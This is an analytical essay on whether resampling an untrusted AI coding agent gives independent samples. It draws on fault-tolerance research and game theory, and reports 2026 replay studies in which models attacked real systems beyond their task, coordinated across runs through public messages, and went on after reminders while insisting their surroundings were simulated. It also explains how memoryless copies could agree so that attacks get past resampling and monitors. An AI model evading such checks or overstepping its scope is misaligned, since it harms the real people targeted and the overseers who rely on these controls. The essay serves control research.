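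Knight and Leveson published the best-known test, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, in 1986. They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program from the same specification for a simplified anti-missile system. The program had to read up to 100 radar points, check fifteen geometric conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately and were told not to discuss the project. Each program then had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated tests. The sets differed so that the screening would not remove the same faults from every program.

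The researchers ran all 27 programs on one million further random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program. The students' programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs.

To see how many joint failures to expect, let pᵢ be the measured failure rate of program i. If the programs fail independently, the chance that none of them fails on a given input is

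P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₂₇)

and the chance that exactly one fails is

P₁ = P₀ · [p₁/(1 − p₁) + p₂/(1 − p₂) + … + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)]

The chance that two or more programs fail together is 1 − P₀ − P₁. Over a million inputs, that predicts about 127 joint failures, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Knight and Leveson observed 1,255, including two inputs on which eight programs failed at once.

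Every shared fault that the researchers had found by then involved programs from both universities, so one university's teaching could not explain the joint failures. Program 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and program 20, from Irvine, failed on 936. If their failures had been independent, the expected overlap would have been less than one input. Program 20 failed on all 323 inputs that program 8 failed on, so an engineer who used it as a backup for program 8 would have gained nothing.

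Some of the shared mistakes were easy to understand afterwards. A program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle they form at one of the points. The points are in line if the angle is either 180 degrees or zero, and more than one student forgot the zero case. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which goes wrong in borderline cases because computers round their numbers. This mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures per program but only eight joint failures, so programs with the same mistake do not always fail on the same inputs.

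Knight and Leveson concluded that the reliability of N-version programming may be lower than the independence calculation predicts, not that the method fails. They tested one problem, with programs of at most about 1,000 lines. Most of the programmers had little professional experience, but the program written by the one with the most experience in this type of software also shared several faults with others. Shape of Code reports that later experiments replicated the result, with varying proportions of shared faults.

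This experiment is closer than Gray's to what happens when a company resamples a coding agent. Gray's machines reran a finished program, while an agent given the same task again writes a new one. Programs written by AI also fail together. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 agent-written programs and counted 429 joint failures, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Voting in groups of three still cut the average number of failures by about two thirds.

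### Some inputs are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why programmers who never spoke to each other can fail on the same inputs. They imagined the whole population of programmers who might write a given program, and defined θ(x) as the share whose version would fail on input x. If a project picks its programmers at random from this population, their failures on any one input are independent, each with probability θ(x). But θ is practically zero on most inputs and may be 5% or 10% on a few difficult ones. When one version fails, the input is more likely to be a difficult one, so another version is more likely to fail on it too. In the same way, one attack by the agent made another more likely.

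Eckhardt and Lee proved that versions fail independently, averaged over all inputs, only if θ is the same on practically every input. Two versions fail together more often than they would if they were independent, and the excess is the variance of θ, just as it was the variance of p for two samples from the agent.

The effect can be large even when θ is low everywhere. In one of their hypothetical cases, on about 99% of inputs no programmer fails, and on the rest at most a tenth do. A single version fails on about two in 10,000 inputs. If failures were independent, five versions would be enough to bring the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion, but the correct calculation gives seventeen.

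If more than half of all programmers fail on some input, adding versions makes a majority vote worse on that input. With θ = 0.6, one version fails 60% of the time, and a majority vote among five fails 68% of the time. The same problem affects any scheme that accepts whatever most samples agree on, because on an input where the agent usually attacks, most samples will probably be attacks. It doesn't affect a company with a perfect monitor, which needs only one harmless patch out of five. At the same 60% rate, all five would be attacks only 8% of the time.

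### Changing the input

The other classical way to handle Bohrbugs is to keep the program and change its input. Ammann and Knight (1986), in *Data Diversity*, observed that many faults cause failure only in special cases, and that a program can often express the same input in many logically equivalent ways. So the system can rewrite the input, rerun the program, and either vote on the results or accept the first one that passes a check. Ammann and Knight (1988), in *Data diversity*, called the second method a retry block.

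The anti-missile program has conditions that suit this. Moving three radar points by the same distance in the same direction changes their coordinates, and with them the rounding, but not whether the points fit inside a circle of a given size. A program that failed on a borderline case may therefore get the shifted version right. The shift would not help the student who forgot the zero angle, because three points in a line would still be in a line and the program would make the same mistake again.

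Re-expression therefore works when the inputs that cause failure form a small region that an equivalent input can escape, but not when the fault concerns the meaning of the input, which all equivalent versions share. Unlike resampling, re-expression changes the input, which makes it attractive for an input-conditioned policy, where the input determines the outcome.

### A bug has no aims

All of this work concerns mistakes. Fault tolerance was designed for random errors, and Coffman and Gearhart (2024), in *Diversity as an Enabler for Cyber Resilience*, complain that many critical systems still don't properly account for deliberate attacks. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, credits Anderson and Roger Needham with describing security engineering as "programming Satan's computer". An ordinary program only has to work reliably on Murphy's computer, where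 things go wrong by accident.

In Eckhardt and Lee's theory, θ is high where the problem is difficult, regardless of how much damage a failure would do or how likely anyone is to notice it. The student who forgot the zero angle did not choose the inputs on which the mistake would matter, but a malicious model may choose where to fail, so its attacks could be concentrated on a few tasks like the invoice bug.

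Testing is also less effective against an untrusted model. Gray's argument that mature software contains few Bohrbugs relies on testers being able to trigger them, and a Bohrbug that crashes the live service will also crash a test machine given the same input. But a model may notice that an input looks like a test and hold back, so testing could miss even its most consistent attacks.

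## Does a model without memory give independent samples?

A bug has no aims, but several copies of a model could share one. The copies can't communicate through an interface that keeps nothing between calls. The company's coding agent starts each of the four invoice patches from the same bug report and the same code, with no information about which patch it is writing or what the other copies wrote. The four patches are therefore independent, provided that each call also gets fresh random numbers, but this doesn't imply that at least one of them will probably be harmless.

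### Independent samples can always agree

For two samples on an input with attack probability p, **independence given the input** means only that

P(both samples are attacks | input) = p × p

Hydari and Iqbal set out a formal model of an agent that shows what independence requires. Once the model, its settings and the hardware's arithmetic are fixed, each output is a function of two things:

output = f(S, R)

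S is the agent's state, which includes the task, the conversation so far, any notes and the files it can see. R is the state of the random number generator. If two calls start from the same S and get unrelated values of R, their outputs are independent given S. Fresh random numbers and no stored state are therefore enough for this conditional independence.

However, S alone may determine whether the output is an attack, with the random numbers affecting only the details of the patch. If S leads to an attack, every sample is an attack, so p is 1 and the formula still holds, because 1 × 1 = 1. The samples are independent but never differ in whether they attack, just as tosses of a coin with heads on both sides are independent but always land heads.

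The all-or-nothing policy thus meets the independence condition on every input, but resampling still doesn't help against it. Wiping every record between calls makes the samples independent, but it doesn't show a company whether the agent's decision varies.

### What forgetting prevents

Game theorists have studied how well a decision-maker without memory can coordinate its own actions. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) imagine a driver in a bar who is planning the trip home. The first highway exit leads to a disastrous area (a payoff of 0), the second leads home (4), and passing both means a night in a motel (1). The driver is absent-minded and can't tell at an exit whether it is the first or the second, so any rule adopted in the bar will apply at both.

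No fixed rule gets the driver home. "Exit" pays 0 and "continue" pays 1. But suppose the driver continues with probability c at each exit, with a fresh random draw each time. The expected payoff is

0·(1 − c) + 4·c(1 − c) + 1·c² = 4c − 3c²

The slope, 4 − 6c, is zero at c = 2/3, where the payoff is 4/3. The driver then gets home two times in nine, reaches the motel four times in nine, and takes the wrong exit a third of the time. Tossing a fair coin at each exit gives a slightly lower payoff, 1.25.

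The driver has to make a fresh random draw at each exit. If he tosses a coin once in the bar and follows the result all night, he will do the same thing at both exits, so his average payoff can't exceed 1. Sharing a random seed between two samples from the agent has the same effect, because one draw determines both.

Piccione and Rubinstein thought the example paradoxical. A driver who planned to continue might reason on the road that he is equally likely to be at either exit, so leaving is worth 2 on average. He might then want to abandon his plan although nothing has changed. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, replied that planning and acting involve different considerations but are not inconsistent. Piccione and Rubinstein reviewed this and other replies in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997). Most of the proposed solutions have the driver exit with probability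 1/3, and one with probability 5/9. The dispute makes little difference to resampling, since in all these solutions the driver is equally likely to leave at each exit he reaches.

In one of the replies, Itzhak Gilboa replaced the driver with two agents who are equally likely to come first. If one always exits and the other always continues, the average payoff is 2. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that the original driver cannot achieve this, because it requires two different rules and the driver has only one.

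Copies of a language model are in much the same position as the driver. Piccione and Rubinstein mention mathematician John Isbell's older reading of such problems, in which the decision-maker is an organisation whose many agents share the same interests and act at different times on shared instructions. For copies of a model, those instructions are the weights, the numbers fixed by training. Isbell also showed that randomising can beat every fixed rule only if the decision-maker may face the same situation twice without noticing. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) goes further and says that absent-mindedness requires randomisation, but whether randomising helps in a particular case depends on the payoffs.

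### When the goal is to agree

The driver's difficulty is that getting home takes different actions at the two exits. Suppose instead that k copies of a model succeed only if they all act alike. If each attacks with probability q, the chance of success is

qᵏ + (1 − q)ᵏ

For four copies, the probability that all make the same choice is 1/8 at q = 1/2 and 1 at q = 0 or q = 1. Copies that follow the same fixed rule always agree, without memory or communication, and randomising only adds a chance that they disagree.

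A model that wants an attack to get past resampling has a goal of this kind. With four samples and a perfect monitor, the company runs an attack only if all four patches are attacks. Copies that each attack with probability 2/3 manage this 20% of the time, and copies that always attack on this input manage it every time. The position is very different if the goal is for exactly one of the four copies to attack:

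| Goal for four copies | Best fixed rule | Best rule with a fresh draw for each copy | Copies that know their number |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four attack | 100% | 100% (q = 1) | 100% |
| Exactly one attacks | 0% | 42% (q = 1/4) | 100% |

Lack of memory therefore rules out deliberate turn-taking, such as attacking only on the third sample. It doesn't rule out agreement.

Agreement is harder when there are many ways to attack and the copies must all choose the same one, but even strangers can often coordinate without communicating. The economist Thomas Schelling asked students when and where they would meet someone in New York if they couldn't talk beforehand. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. Copies of a model have an easier task than Schelling's students because they run the same calculation on the same input.

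An assessment Anthropic published in September 2026 describes security tests in which Claude models attacked real outside systems, because a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. Four separate runs of Claude Opus 4.7 on one test all attacked the same company, which shared its name with the test's fictional target. Anthropic found no sign of coordination between agents in any of the incidents. The four runs show that separate runs can settle on the same target because of the same cue. They can't be used to estimate how often the model attacks on that test, because Anthropic was looking for runs that had gone wrong.

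### One draw counted several times

Independence can also fail for mundane reasons. If the agent attacks with probability 0.5 on the invoice task, four independent patches will all be attacks about 6% of the time. But if the four are copies of one patch, they will all be attacks 50% of the time, and the company gains nothing from the extra three.

A repeated seed can cause this even if nobody chose it. According to the documentation page *Reproducibility*, vLLM, a program that many organisations use to run language models, sets the seed to 0 by default, so results stay consistent from one run of the program to the next even at temperatures above zero. The random number generator produces new numbers while the program keeps running, but a company that restarted the program for every patch might get the same numbers each time.

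Caches can also prevent samples from being independent. A cache stores answers and reuses them when a request is repeated, but resampling needs a new answer each time. Inspect, a testing tool from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reuses a stored answer only if the model, prompt, settings, tools and repetition number all match. Without the repetition number, the second request for the same patch would return the first patch.

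Promptfoo, another testing tool, also stores each repetition separately, but rerunning the whole test can return the stored answers. A researcher who draws four samples today and four more tomorrow may therefore have only four samples, each counted twice. At p = 0.5, the chance that all eight are attacks is then 1 in 16, rather than the 1 in 256 expected from eight independent samples. The researcher has to switch the cache off to get new samples.

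At temperature zero, the remaining variation comes mostly from how requests are batched. Removing it slows the model, by 61.5% with Thinking Machines Lab's method and by about 34% on average with LMSYS's version. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes a way to reduce the slowdown by enforcing identical results only for the requests that need them. Many services will probably keep giving slightly different answers to identical requests.

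This leftover variation is a poor substitute for sampling. It changes a choice only when two options are nearly tied, so it would rarely overturn a strong preference for attacking. Separate samples can also share it, since requests that a server handles under the same load may get the same rounding. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) treats it as a shift in the token probabilities, which can matter above temperature zero as well. The attack probability on one input could then vary slightly with server load, and samples drawn close together in time would share any shift.

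### Different words, same choice

Separate samples may still be very alike. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that language models repeat themselves when given open-ended requests, and that different models also give similar answers. In one example, two models wrote identical mottos for a social media page about success and wealth.

Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, extended the question to 13 languages. They gave 390 open-ended prompts to 23 models and drew 50 answers per prompt from each model at a temperature of 1. They turned every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how closely pairs of answers matched, with 1 for a perfect match. The average was 0.857 for two answers from the same model, 0.750 for answers from two different models, and 0.657 for answers from two different people. The models' answers were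 also more alike than people's on a cruder measure, the overlap in four-character sequences, so the result doesn't depend on how the researchers represented meaning. On this evidence, drawing again from one model gives less variety than asking a different model.

The similarity of the ideas is harder to judge. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out that any two answers to the same prompt share a topic and a format. Among pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, they found that 20% to 32% still had similarity scores above 0.8, the threshold the 2025 paper had used as a sign of convergence. A high similarity score is therefore weak evidence that two answers make the same choice.

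So they also looked at the choices directly. They asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and had another model label what each of the 750 answers compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, and in 85.1% of the 617 answers that committed to a single metaphor. The models mostly made the same choice in different words, though they had no means of agreeing on it. Time produced some of the least varied answers of the twelve topics that the researchers tried.

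None of this makes the samples dependent. If a model picks the river 85% of the time, four independent answers will all be rivers about 52% of the time, as the formula pᵏ predicts. A company that sees four similar patches can't tell from the similarity whether its software replayed one draw or the agent has a strong preference. New seeds or an empty cache can fix a sampling fault, but they won't change the agent's preference.

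Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably increased the measured variety. But the new answers are not resamples, because the input has changed. Variety can also be a sign of failure. In Davey and colleagues' study, some of the smallest models seemed highly diverse in Japanese and Basque because their output had become incoherent. Likewise, a setting that makes the invoice patches differ more may only be making them worse.

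### Notes, rejections and messages from other runs

Piccione and Rubinstein assume that the driver has no outside device for keeping track of the exits. A pencil mark on the dashboard would solve the problem. The driver would make the mark at the first exit and continue, then see it at the second and turn off. He would get home every time and collect the full payoff of 4.

A coding agent often has access to traces of its earlier attempts. If it leaves a note in the working folder on its first attempt, it can read that note on the second and detect that it has run before. Hydari and Iqbal list memory and retrieved documents among the reasons why a call that looks repeated "is not actually repeated under the same conditions". To repeat the call properly, the company has to give the agent exactly what it received the first time, including the same notes, tools and retrieved documents.

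Telling the agent that its last patch was rejected also changes the input. If the attack probability was 0.5 at first and is p′ after the rejection, the chance that both patches are attacks is 0.5 × p′, not 0.25. That chance is 0.05 if the rejection lowers the attack probability to 0.1, and 0.45 if the rejection raises it to 0.9. The company can't calculate the chance of two attacks from the first attack probability alone, because it also depends on how the agent reacts to the rejection.

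Challenging a model doesn't reliably make it more cautious. In replays of another of the security tests, Anthropic's researchers interrupted Claude Mythos 5 at various stages and asked whether it could be doing harm outside the test. When the model conceded some chance of harm, they asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it withdrew the concession and insisted that everything around it was simulated. It stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%. The researchers were questioning the model, not rejecting a sample, but the result is a reason not to assume that a second attempt after criticism will be safer.

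State can also pass between runs through the outside world. In July 2026, AISI ran a security challenge 122 times with seven models, with internet access and some of the developers' safety filters switched off. In 10 of the runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts and materials it had left behind. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* reports that the agents ran in separate, isolated sessions, and that one posted rules for the others and asked them to share any solutions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines a different incident, in which OpenAI agents coordinated over several days through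 a shared message board.

The rate of 10 in 122 is harder to interpret because the runs were not independent. AISI says that the 19 unsanctioned actions it counted were not separate incidents. Most came from one sustained effort by a single agent. The company faces the same problem if it gives each of its four attempts a separate folder but lets them all read from and write to the same website or code repository. One copy can then leave a message there about which part another should play, which their lack of memory would otherwise prevent.

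### The transcript as a common cause

Samples can be strongly correlated even when no message passes between them, because they can share earlier steps. An agent may take fifty steps to fix the invoice bug, writing the final edit in the last one. At each step, it receives the **transcript**, a record of its earlier steps that includes its reasoning and the results from its tools. If the company resamples only the last step, all the samples share the first forty-nine.

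Samples from a model without memory can be correlated because they share a transcript, just as two strangers may both carry umbrellas because they heard the same forecast. Seeing one umbrella gives you reason to expect the other, although neither stranger influenced the other. Someone who already knows the forecast learns nothing new about the second umbrella from seeing the first.

Suppose that in 30% of runs the agent settles on an attack early and writes a plan for it into the transcript. Each sample of the last step is then an attack with probability 0.95 if the transcript contains a plan and 0.01 if it doesn't. The average attack probability is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.01, or about 29%. Five independent samples at that rate would all be attacks about 0.2% of the time. Because the five samples share a transcript, they are all attacks about 23% of the time (0.3 × 0.95⁵). The correlation r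 between samples is 0.9, even though they are independent given the transcript. Resampling from before the plan was written would avoid much of this correlation.

Anthropic's researchers found the same correlation when they asked Mythos 5 about harm at many points in its transcript. They note that more answers from the same points would have added very little precision, because answers drawn at one point tend to agree. The model's answers also shifted when its transcript changed. Long runs exceed the amount of text a model can take in, so the software occasionally replaces the transcript with a summary. Before the second replacement, Mythos 5 almost never conceded that its actions might have real effects. Immediately afterwards it did so about 40% of the time, and the rate later settled near 30%, though the model and task hadn't changed. This evidence comes from only one run, however, and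 the rate had fallen after the first replacement.

A more controlled experiment tested whether the model was carrying on mainly because it had already started. The researchers replayed Mythos 5 from points close to its harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. They varied how many of the model's own turns came between the reminder and the next action:

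| Position of the reminder | Replays that stopped | Chance that five replays all continue |
|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 0% | 100% |
| Three turns earlier | 40% | 8% |
| Two turns earlier | 45% | 5% |
| One turn earlier | 55% | 2% |
| Immediately before | 90% | 0.001% |

The last column follows from the second if every replay has the same chance of stopping. The researchers replayed from more than one point, and the chance of stopping could differ between points. The true chances may therefore be higher than those in the last column, for the same reason that an uneven attack policy leaves more risk than an even one.

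The same reminder stopped fewer than half as many replays when it came after three more turns of the model's own activity. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and saw the same pattern in the two other incidents it studied closely. It cautions that its replays begin from transcripts that already contain harmful behaviour, so the model may partly be continuing what it finds there, which limits what the replays can show about its original reasons. But a company that resamples a late step also starts from such a transcript, and the momentum effect applies to all its samples.

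The same uncertainty applies to an agent's successive decisions within one run. An agent with a small and fairly independent chance of stopping at each step will probably stop eventually, but one whose decisions are largely correlated could go on indefinitely. Anthropic considers both possibilities for one of its models and says it doesn't know which is more likely.

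## Do the harmful choices of current models vary when a situation is replayed?

To test whether a model's decision varies, researchers can restore the transcript that preceded a harmful action and let the model continue from there many times. In 2026, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute did this with models that had acted against real people or systems during security tests. The models' decisions varied widely at some points and hardly at all at others. Small changes to the transcript could move the rate of harmful action from almost 100% to almost zero.

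"Harmful action" is a safer term here than "attack", because these models took harmful actions to try to complete an assigned task. The arithmetic is the same if p is the share of samples that contain a harmful action.

### What the July incident rates leave open

According to AISI's counts from its July 2026 tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35 (3%). Five other models did so in none of their 44 combined runs.

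If every Mythos 5 run had an independent 21% chance of going wrong, five runs would all go wrong about four times in 10,000. But the inputs differed between runs. The runs used two simulated networks, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task look impossible to solve within its limits. Some agents also found material that earlier runs had left online. The faulty prompts can't fully explain the unsanctioned actions, because some agents took them even when they had the instructions they needed. Still, the 21% could be an average over inputs with very different values of p, and resampling might help with only some of them.

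### Replaying a single decision

Anthropic's assessment from September 2026 comes closer to measuring p on one input. The researchers picked two points in a transcript in which Mythos 5 went on to attack outside systems. At the earlier point, the model was still finding out what it could reach and had done no harm. Nine actions later, at the second point, it was about to commit to a harmful plan. The researchers let the model continue for five turns from each point, while another model simulated its tools' responses.

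From the earlier point, Mythos 5 took actions outside its test environment in roughly 74% to 89% of samples, depending on the version of the transcript. The three versions were the original, one with added evidence that the outside systems were real, and one with added evidence that they were fake. From the later point, the rate was about 45% in all three.

The researchers also replayed the transcript of an internal research model that had broken into another organisation's system. In the original run, the model eventually recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of bounds and stopped. When the researchers restarted the run from that point and let the model take up to ten more actions, it stopped in only 5.5% of replays.

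| Replayed decision | Samples that continue | Chance that five samples all continue |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, later point | about 45% | 2% |
| Mythos 5, earlier point | 74% to 89% | 22% to 56% (33% at a rate of 80%) |
| Internal model, where it had originally stopped | 94.5% | 75% |

The last column uses the formula pᵏ with k = 5. With a perfect monitor, five draws would cut the risk from 45% to 2% at the later point in Mythos 5's transcript, but only from 94.5% to 75% for the internal model.

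The internal model's case also shows that a single run can be misleading. The replays suggest that this model rarely stops when it realises that its target is real, but anyone reading only the original transcript, in which it did stop, would conclude that it usually does.

These rates depend heavily on what the researchers counted. In a separate experiment, they replayed the later point in Mythos 5's transcript for a single turn, and the model proceeded with its plan about 77% of the time. At that rate, five samples in a row would be harmful 27% of the time instead of 2%. When they replayed a transcript from Claude Opus 4.7, the model touched a real company's system in 69% of samples, but in most of these it only read pages or data. In 21% of all samples it went further, for example by changing data or trying to get past a login. Five samples would all touch the system about 15% of the time,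 but all five would go further only about 0.04% of the time. A company therefore has to decide what counts as an attack before it can estimate p.

Anthropic doesn't know how strongly successive decisions within a run depend on one another, and this affects how many runs would eventually stop. If each block of ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, half of all runs would stop within about 120 actions and 95% within about 530. If the decisions were perfectly correlated, 5.5% of runs would stop in the first block and the rest would never stop.

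### When the context settles the question

The internal model's decision depended on whether its target was real. The researchers changed the evidence on that question, either by editing the transcript or by writing the first words of the model's next piece of reasoning for it:

| Change | Replays that backed down |
|---|---|
| None | 5.5% |
| Company's name and other details made to look fictitious | 0% |
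| Reasoning begins by stating that the internet is simulated | 0% |
| Reasoning begins with a neutral statement | 14% |
| Reasoning begins by stating that the situation is real | 100% |

The samples varied slightly on the one input that left the question open. For each input that answered the question, all the samples agreed, so the model behaved as if it followed an input-conditioned policy on those inputs and had some within-input variation only on the open one.

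Replays varied more at an earlier stage of the same run, when the model was weighing the evidence about whether the internet it could reach was real. In 75% of replays of that stage, it concluded that the internet was simulated, so five replays would include at least one with a different conclusion about 76% of the time. If the company could resample from that stage, it would have a much better chance of finding a harmless continuation than if it waited until the attack was under way.

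Mythos 5, by contrast, acted harmfully in about 45% of samples from the later point in its transcript, with or without evidence that the outside systems were real. That evidence did raise the share of samples in which it said the systems might be real, from about 11% to 88%. It stopped following its original route only when told explicitly that the target was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to carry out the same plan in 22% of samples.

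For Opus 4.7, permission mattered more than realism. A record showing that the target was an established business lowered the rate only from 69% to 67%. A notice on the target's system forbidding access lowered it to 23%, and a similar note from the operator lowered it to zero. A cue that determines one model's choice can therefore be irrelevant to another's.

### Twenty-five samples and one decision

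The institute later replayed its own most serious incident in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). The researchers started from a summary of the transcript just before Mythos 5 took a harmful step against the maintainer of a software project. They reworded passages that misleadingly described real people as simulated, then added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. At each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16, they let the model continue 25 times, for up to 50 turns each time, with simulated tools.

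Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 samples, even with all 16 clarifications in place. The probability p that a sample is harmful could still be below 1, but if it were below about 0.89, 25 harmful samples in a row would occur less than 5% of the time. At p = 0.89, five samples would all be harmful about 55% of the time, so even in this favourable case resampling would remove less than half of the risk.

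The researchers then added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, and the number of harmful samples fell to 3 in 25. Resampling barely works on the original input, but this change made it work very well. At a rate of 12%, five samples would all be harmful about once in 40,000 times. With only 25 samples, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 31%, but even then all five would be harmful only about 0.3% of the time.

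The answer also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 received the same summaries 225 times and never continued the attack.

Mythos 5's statements varied much more than its actions did. When the researchers asked it directly about the harm, it usually answered, after about four clarifications on average, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task, but its behaviour did not change with its answers. The researchers also identified 15 types of invalid argument that models gave for believing that the maintainer was simulated. One appeared in 90% of Mythos 5's answers and another in only 12%, but all 15 supported the conclusion that let the model carry on. A company that read five such explanations might mistake them for five separate judgements, even though only the reasons differed.

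### The same model in different situations

The replays so far show how much samples vary at one point. To see how much p differs between points, it helps to follow one model across several. Anthropic's researchers gave nine models the three incident transcripts described above, each cut off just before a harmful step, and recorded whether they proceeded on the next turn. Here are the approximate results for three of them:

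| Model | Proceeds in Mythos 5's transcript | Proceeds in the internal model's transcript | Proceeds in Opus 4.7's transcript | Average risk, 1 draw | Average risk, 5 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 20% | 75% | 52% | 49% | 9% |
| Opus 5 | 0% | nearly 100% | 52% | 51% | 35% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 15% | 25% | 18% | 19% | 0.04% |

Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 proceed about equally often on average, but the risk remaining after five draws would be nearly four times as high with Opus 5. Its decision is almost fixed on two of the three transcripts, so resampling can do little to change it. Differences between inputs account for about two thirds of the total variance for Opus 5, a fifth for Opus 4.8 and 1% for Mythos 5.1.

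Three transcripts are far too few to estimate these shares for ordinary use, and Anthropic warns that how a model acts for one turn in another model's transcript is not a reliable guide to what it would do on its own. Mythos 5.1's low and even rates also don't hold everywhere. When replayed from the point where the internal model had originally backed down, Mythos 5.1 backed down only about 14% of the time, so it would continue in all of five samples about 47% of the time.

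The institute's largest evaluation covered more situations. Järviniemi and colleagues used 100 simulated security challenges, each with a stated set of permitted targets, and counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside that set:

| Model | Runs per scenario | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | 2 | 8% |
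| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 5 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 3 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | 0% |

These are averages over scenarios, so we can't tell from them how much resampling would help. If Mythos 5 had a 60% chance of attempting delivery in every scenario, five samples would all be harmful 8% of the time. If it always attempted delivery in 60% of scenarios and never in the rest, all five would be harmful 60% of the time. With the Beta distribution that Wang found for ordinary right and wrong answers, the result would be 34%.

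The counts show that some models' choices vary when the same scenario is replayed. The 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 is a single run in 300, so the other two runs of that scenario must have ended differently. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra through ten of the scenarios five times each in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* and found 26 attempted deliveries in 50 runs. Since 26 is not a multiple of five, at least one scenario produced both outcomes.

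The scenario also mattered. Souly and colleagues had chosen those ten scenarios because they produced the most unsanctioned behaviour in early testing. If the early results had been due to chance, the rate should have fallen to about 29%, the figure for all samples in their evaluation, but it was 52% (26 of 50). When they added one sentence that ruled out every target not listed as permitted, the count fell to 4 of 49.

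Some of the variation in these ten scenarios was in how GPT-6 Astra interpreted a message. In 82% of runs, it asked the operator for permission to take a specific action, and software always sent the same generic reply telling it to proceed using its best judgement. The model treated this reply as permission in 44% of runs.

Anthropic's own simulated challenges gave much higher rates for some of the same models. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The rates were higher partly because Anthropic counted more kinds of harm and partly because the simulator tried to bring out bad behaviour. But Mythos 5's rate also varied across Anthropic's own tests, so a figure such as "60%" describes a model in a particular set of situations. In another set of tasks, Mythos 5 tried to leave its restricted environment in 59% of runs. In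 a third scenario, modelled on an incident involving OpenAI's agents, it never carried out the attack.

### Variation that does not come from the decision

Some runs ended without harm because the attempt failed. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not complete an attack in the institute's 100 scenarios, they mainly cited a practical obstacle. Most of the other models mainly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. The 40% of runs in which Mythos 5 attempted no delivery therefore include some that an obstacle stopped, rather than a decision not to attack. A company whose systems present fewer obstacles might see less variation and more harm. Opus 4.8's 8% may also be too low, because in 153 of its 200 runs the model reached the limit on how much text it could process.

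The simulated world adds variation too. In a multi-turn replay, another language model writes the tools' responses, which differ from run to run. Two runs with the same starting point may diverge because one received a more encouraging response, even if the agent would have reacted identically to identical responses. Single-turn replays avoid this but miss anything the agent does later.

Grading mistakes can also look like variation. Both organisations relied on language models to classify most of the outputs. Suppose an agent attacks every time and the grader misses 5% of the attacks. The measured rate is then 95%, and the formula gives a 77% chance that five samples are all attacks, when the true chance is 100%. Resampling would look useful even though it is useless. Grading errors can also make a model that never attacks seem to attack occasionally. In a separate evaluation of whether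 models sabotage research, UK AISI checked the apparent cases of spontaneous sabotage by hand and attributed them to errors by the model that judged the outputs. Anthropic trusts its comparisons between versions of a transcript more than any single rate, because a grader's errors are more likely to affect both versions alike.

The choice of transcripts raises the rates, because researchers replay transcripts in which something went wrong, and an input that has produced one harmful action is more likely than average to produce another. The model may also be continuing the misconduct already in its transcript, as the experiment with reminders suggested. In the sabotage evaluation, UK AISI also found that models sometimes carried on with misaligned actions already under way, though none started sabotage spontaneously. Rates from the middle of an incident are therefore a poor estimate of p at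 the start of a new task.

### Rare outputs among many inputs

The replays cover a few situations in detail, whereas Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, compared a very large number of inputs. For each input, they estimated the probability that a single output would show a given bad behaviour, the same quantity as p. They tested Claude models released in 2024, mostly by asking for dangerous information, with up to 100,000 requests per substance.

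Many requests had a non-zero probability, below 0.01, of producing a harmful output even when the model nearly always refused. For most of the experiments, the researchers calculated the probability of one particular harmful text directly from the token probabilities, which takes little compute but misses other wordings. They also ran a smaller check on 10,000 requests, sampling at least 100 outputs for each and counting those that contained a telltale keyword. The highest probabilities followed a similar pattern in this check, with more noise.

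That pattern describes how the worst input gets worse as the number of inputs grows. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one request in n exceeds. For large n, Jones and colleagues found that approximately

−log Q(n) = c · n^(−s)

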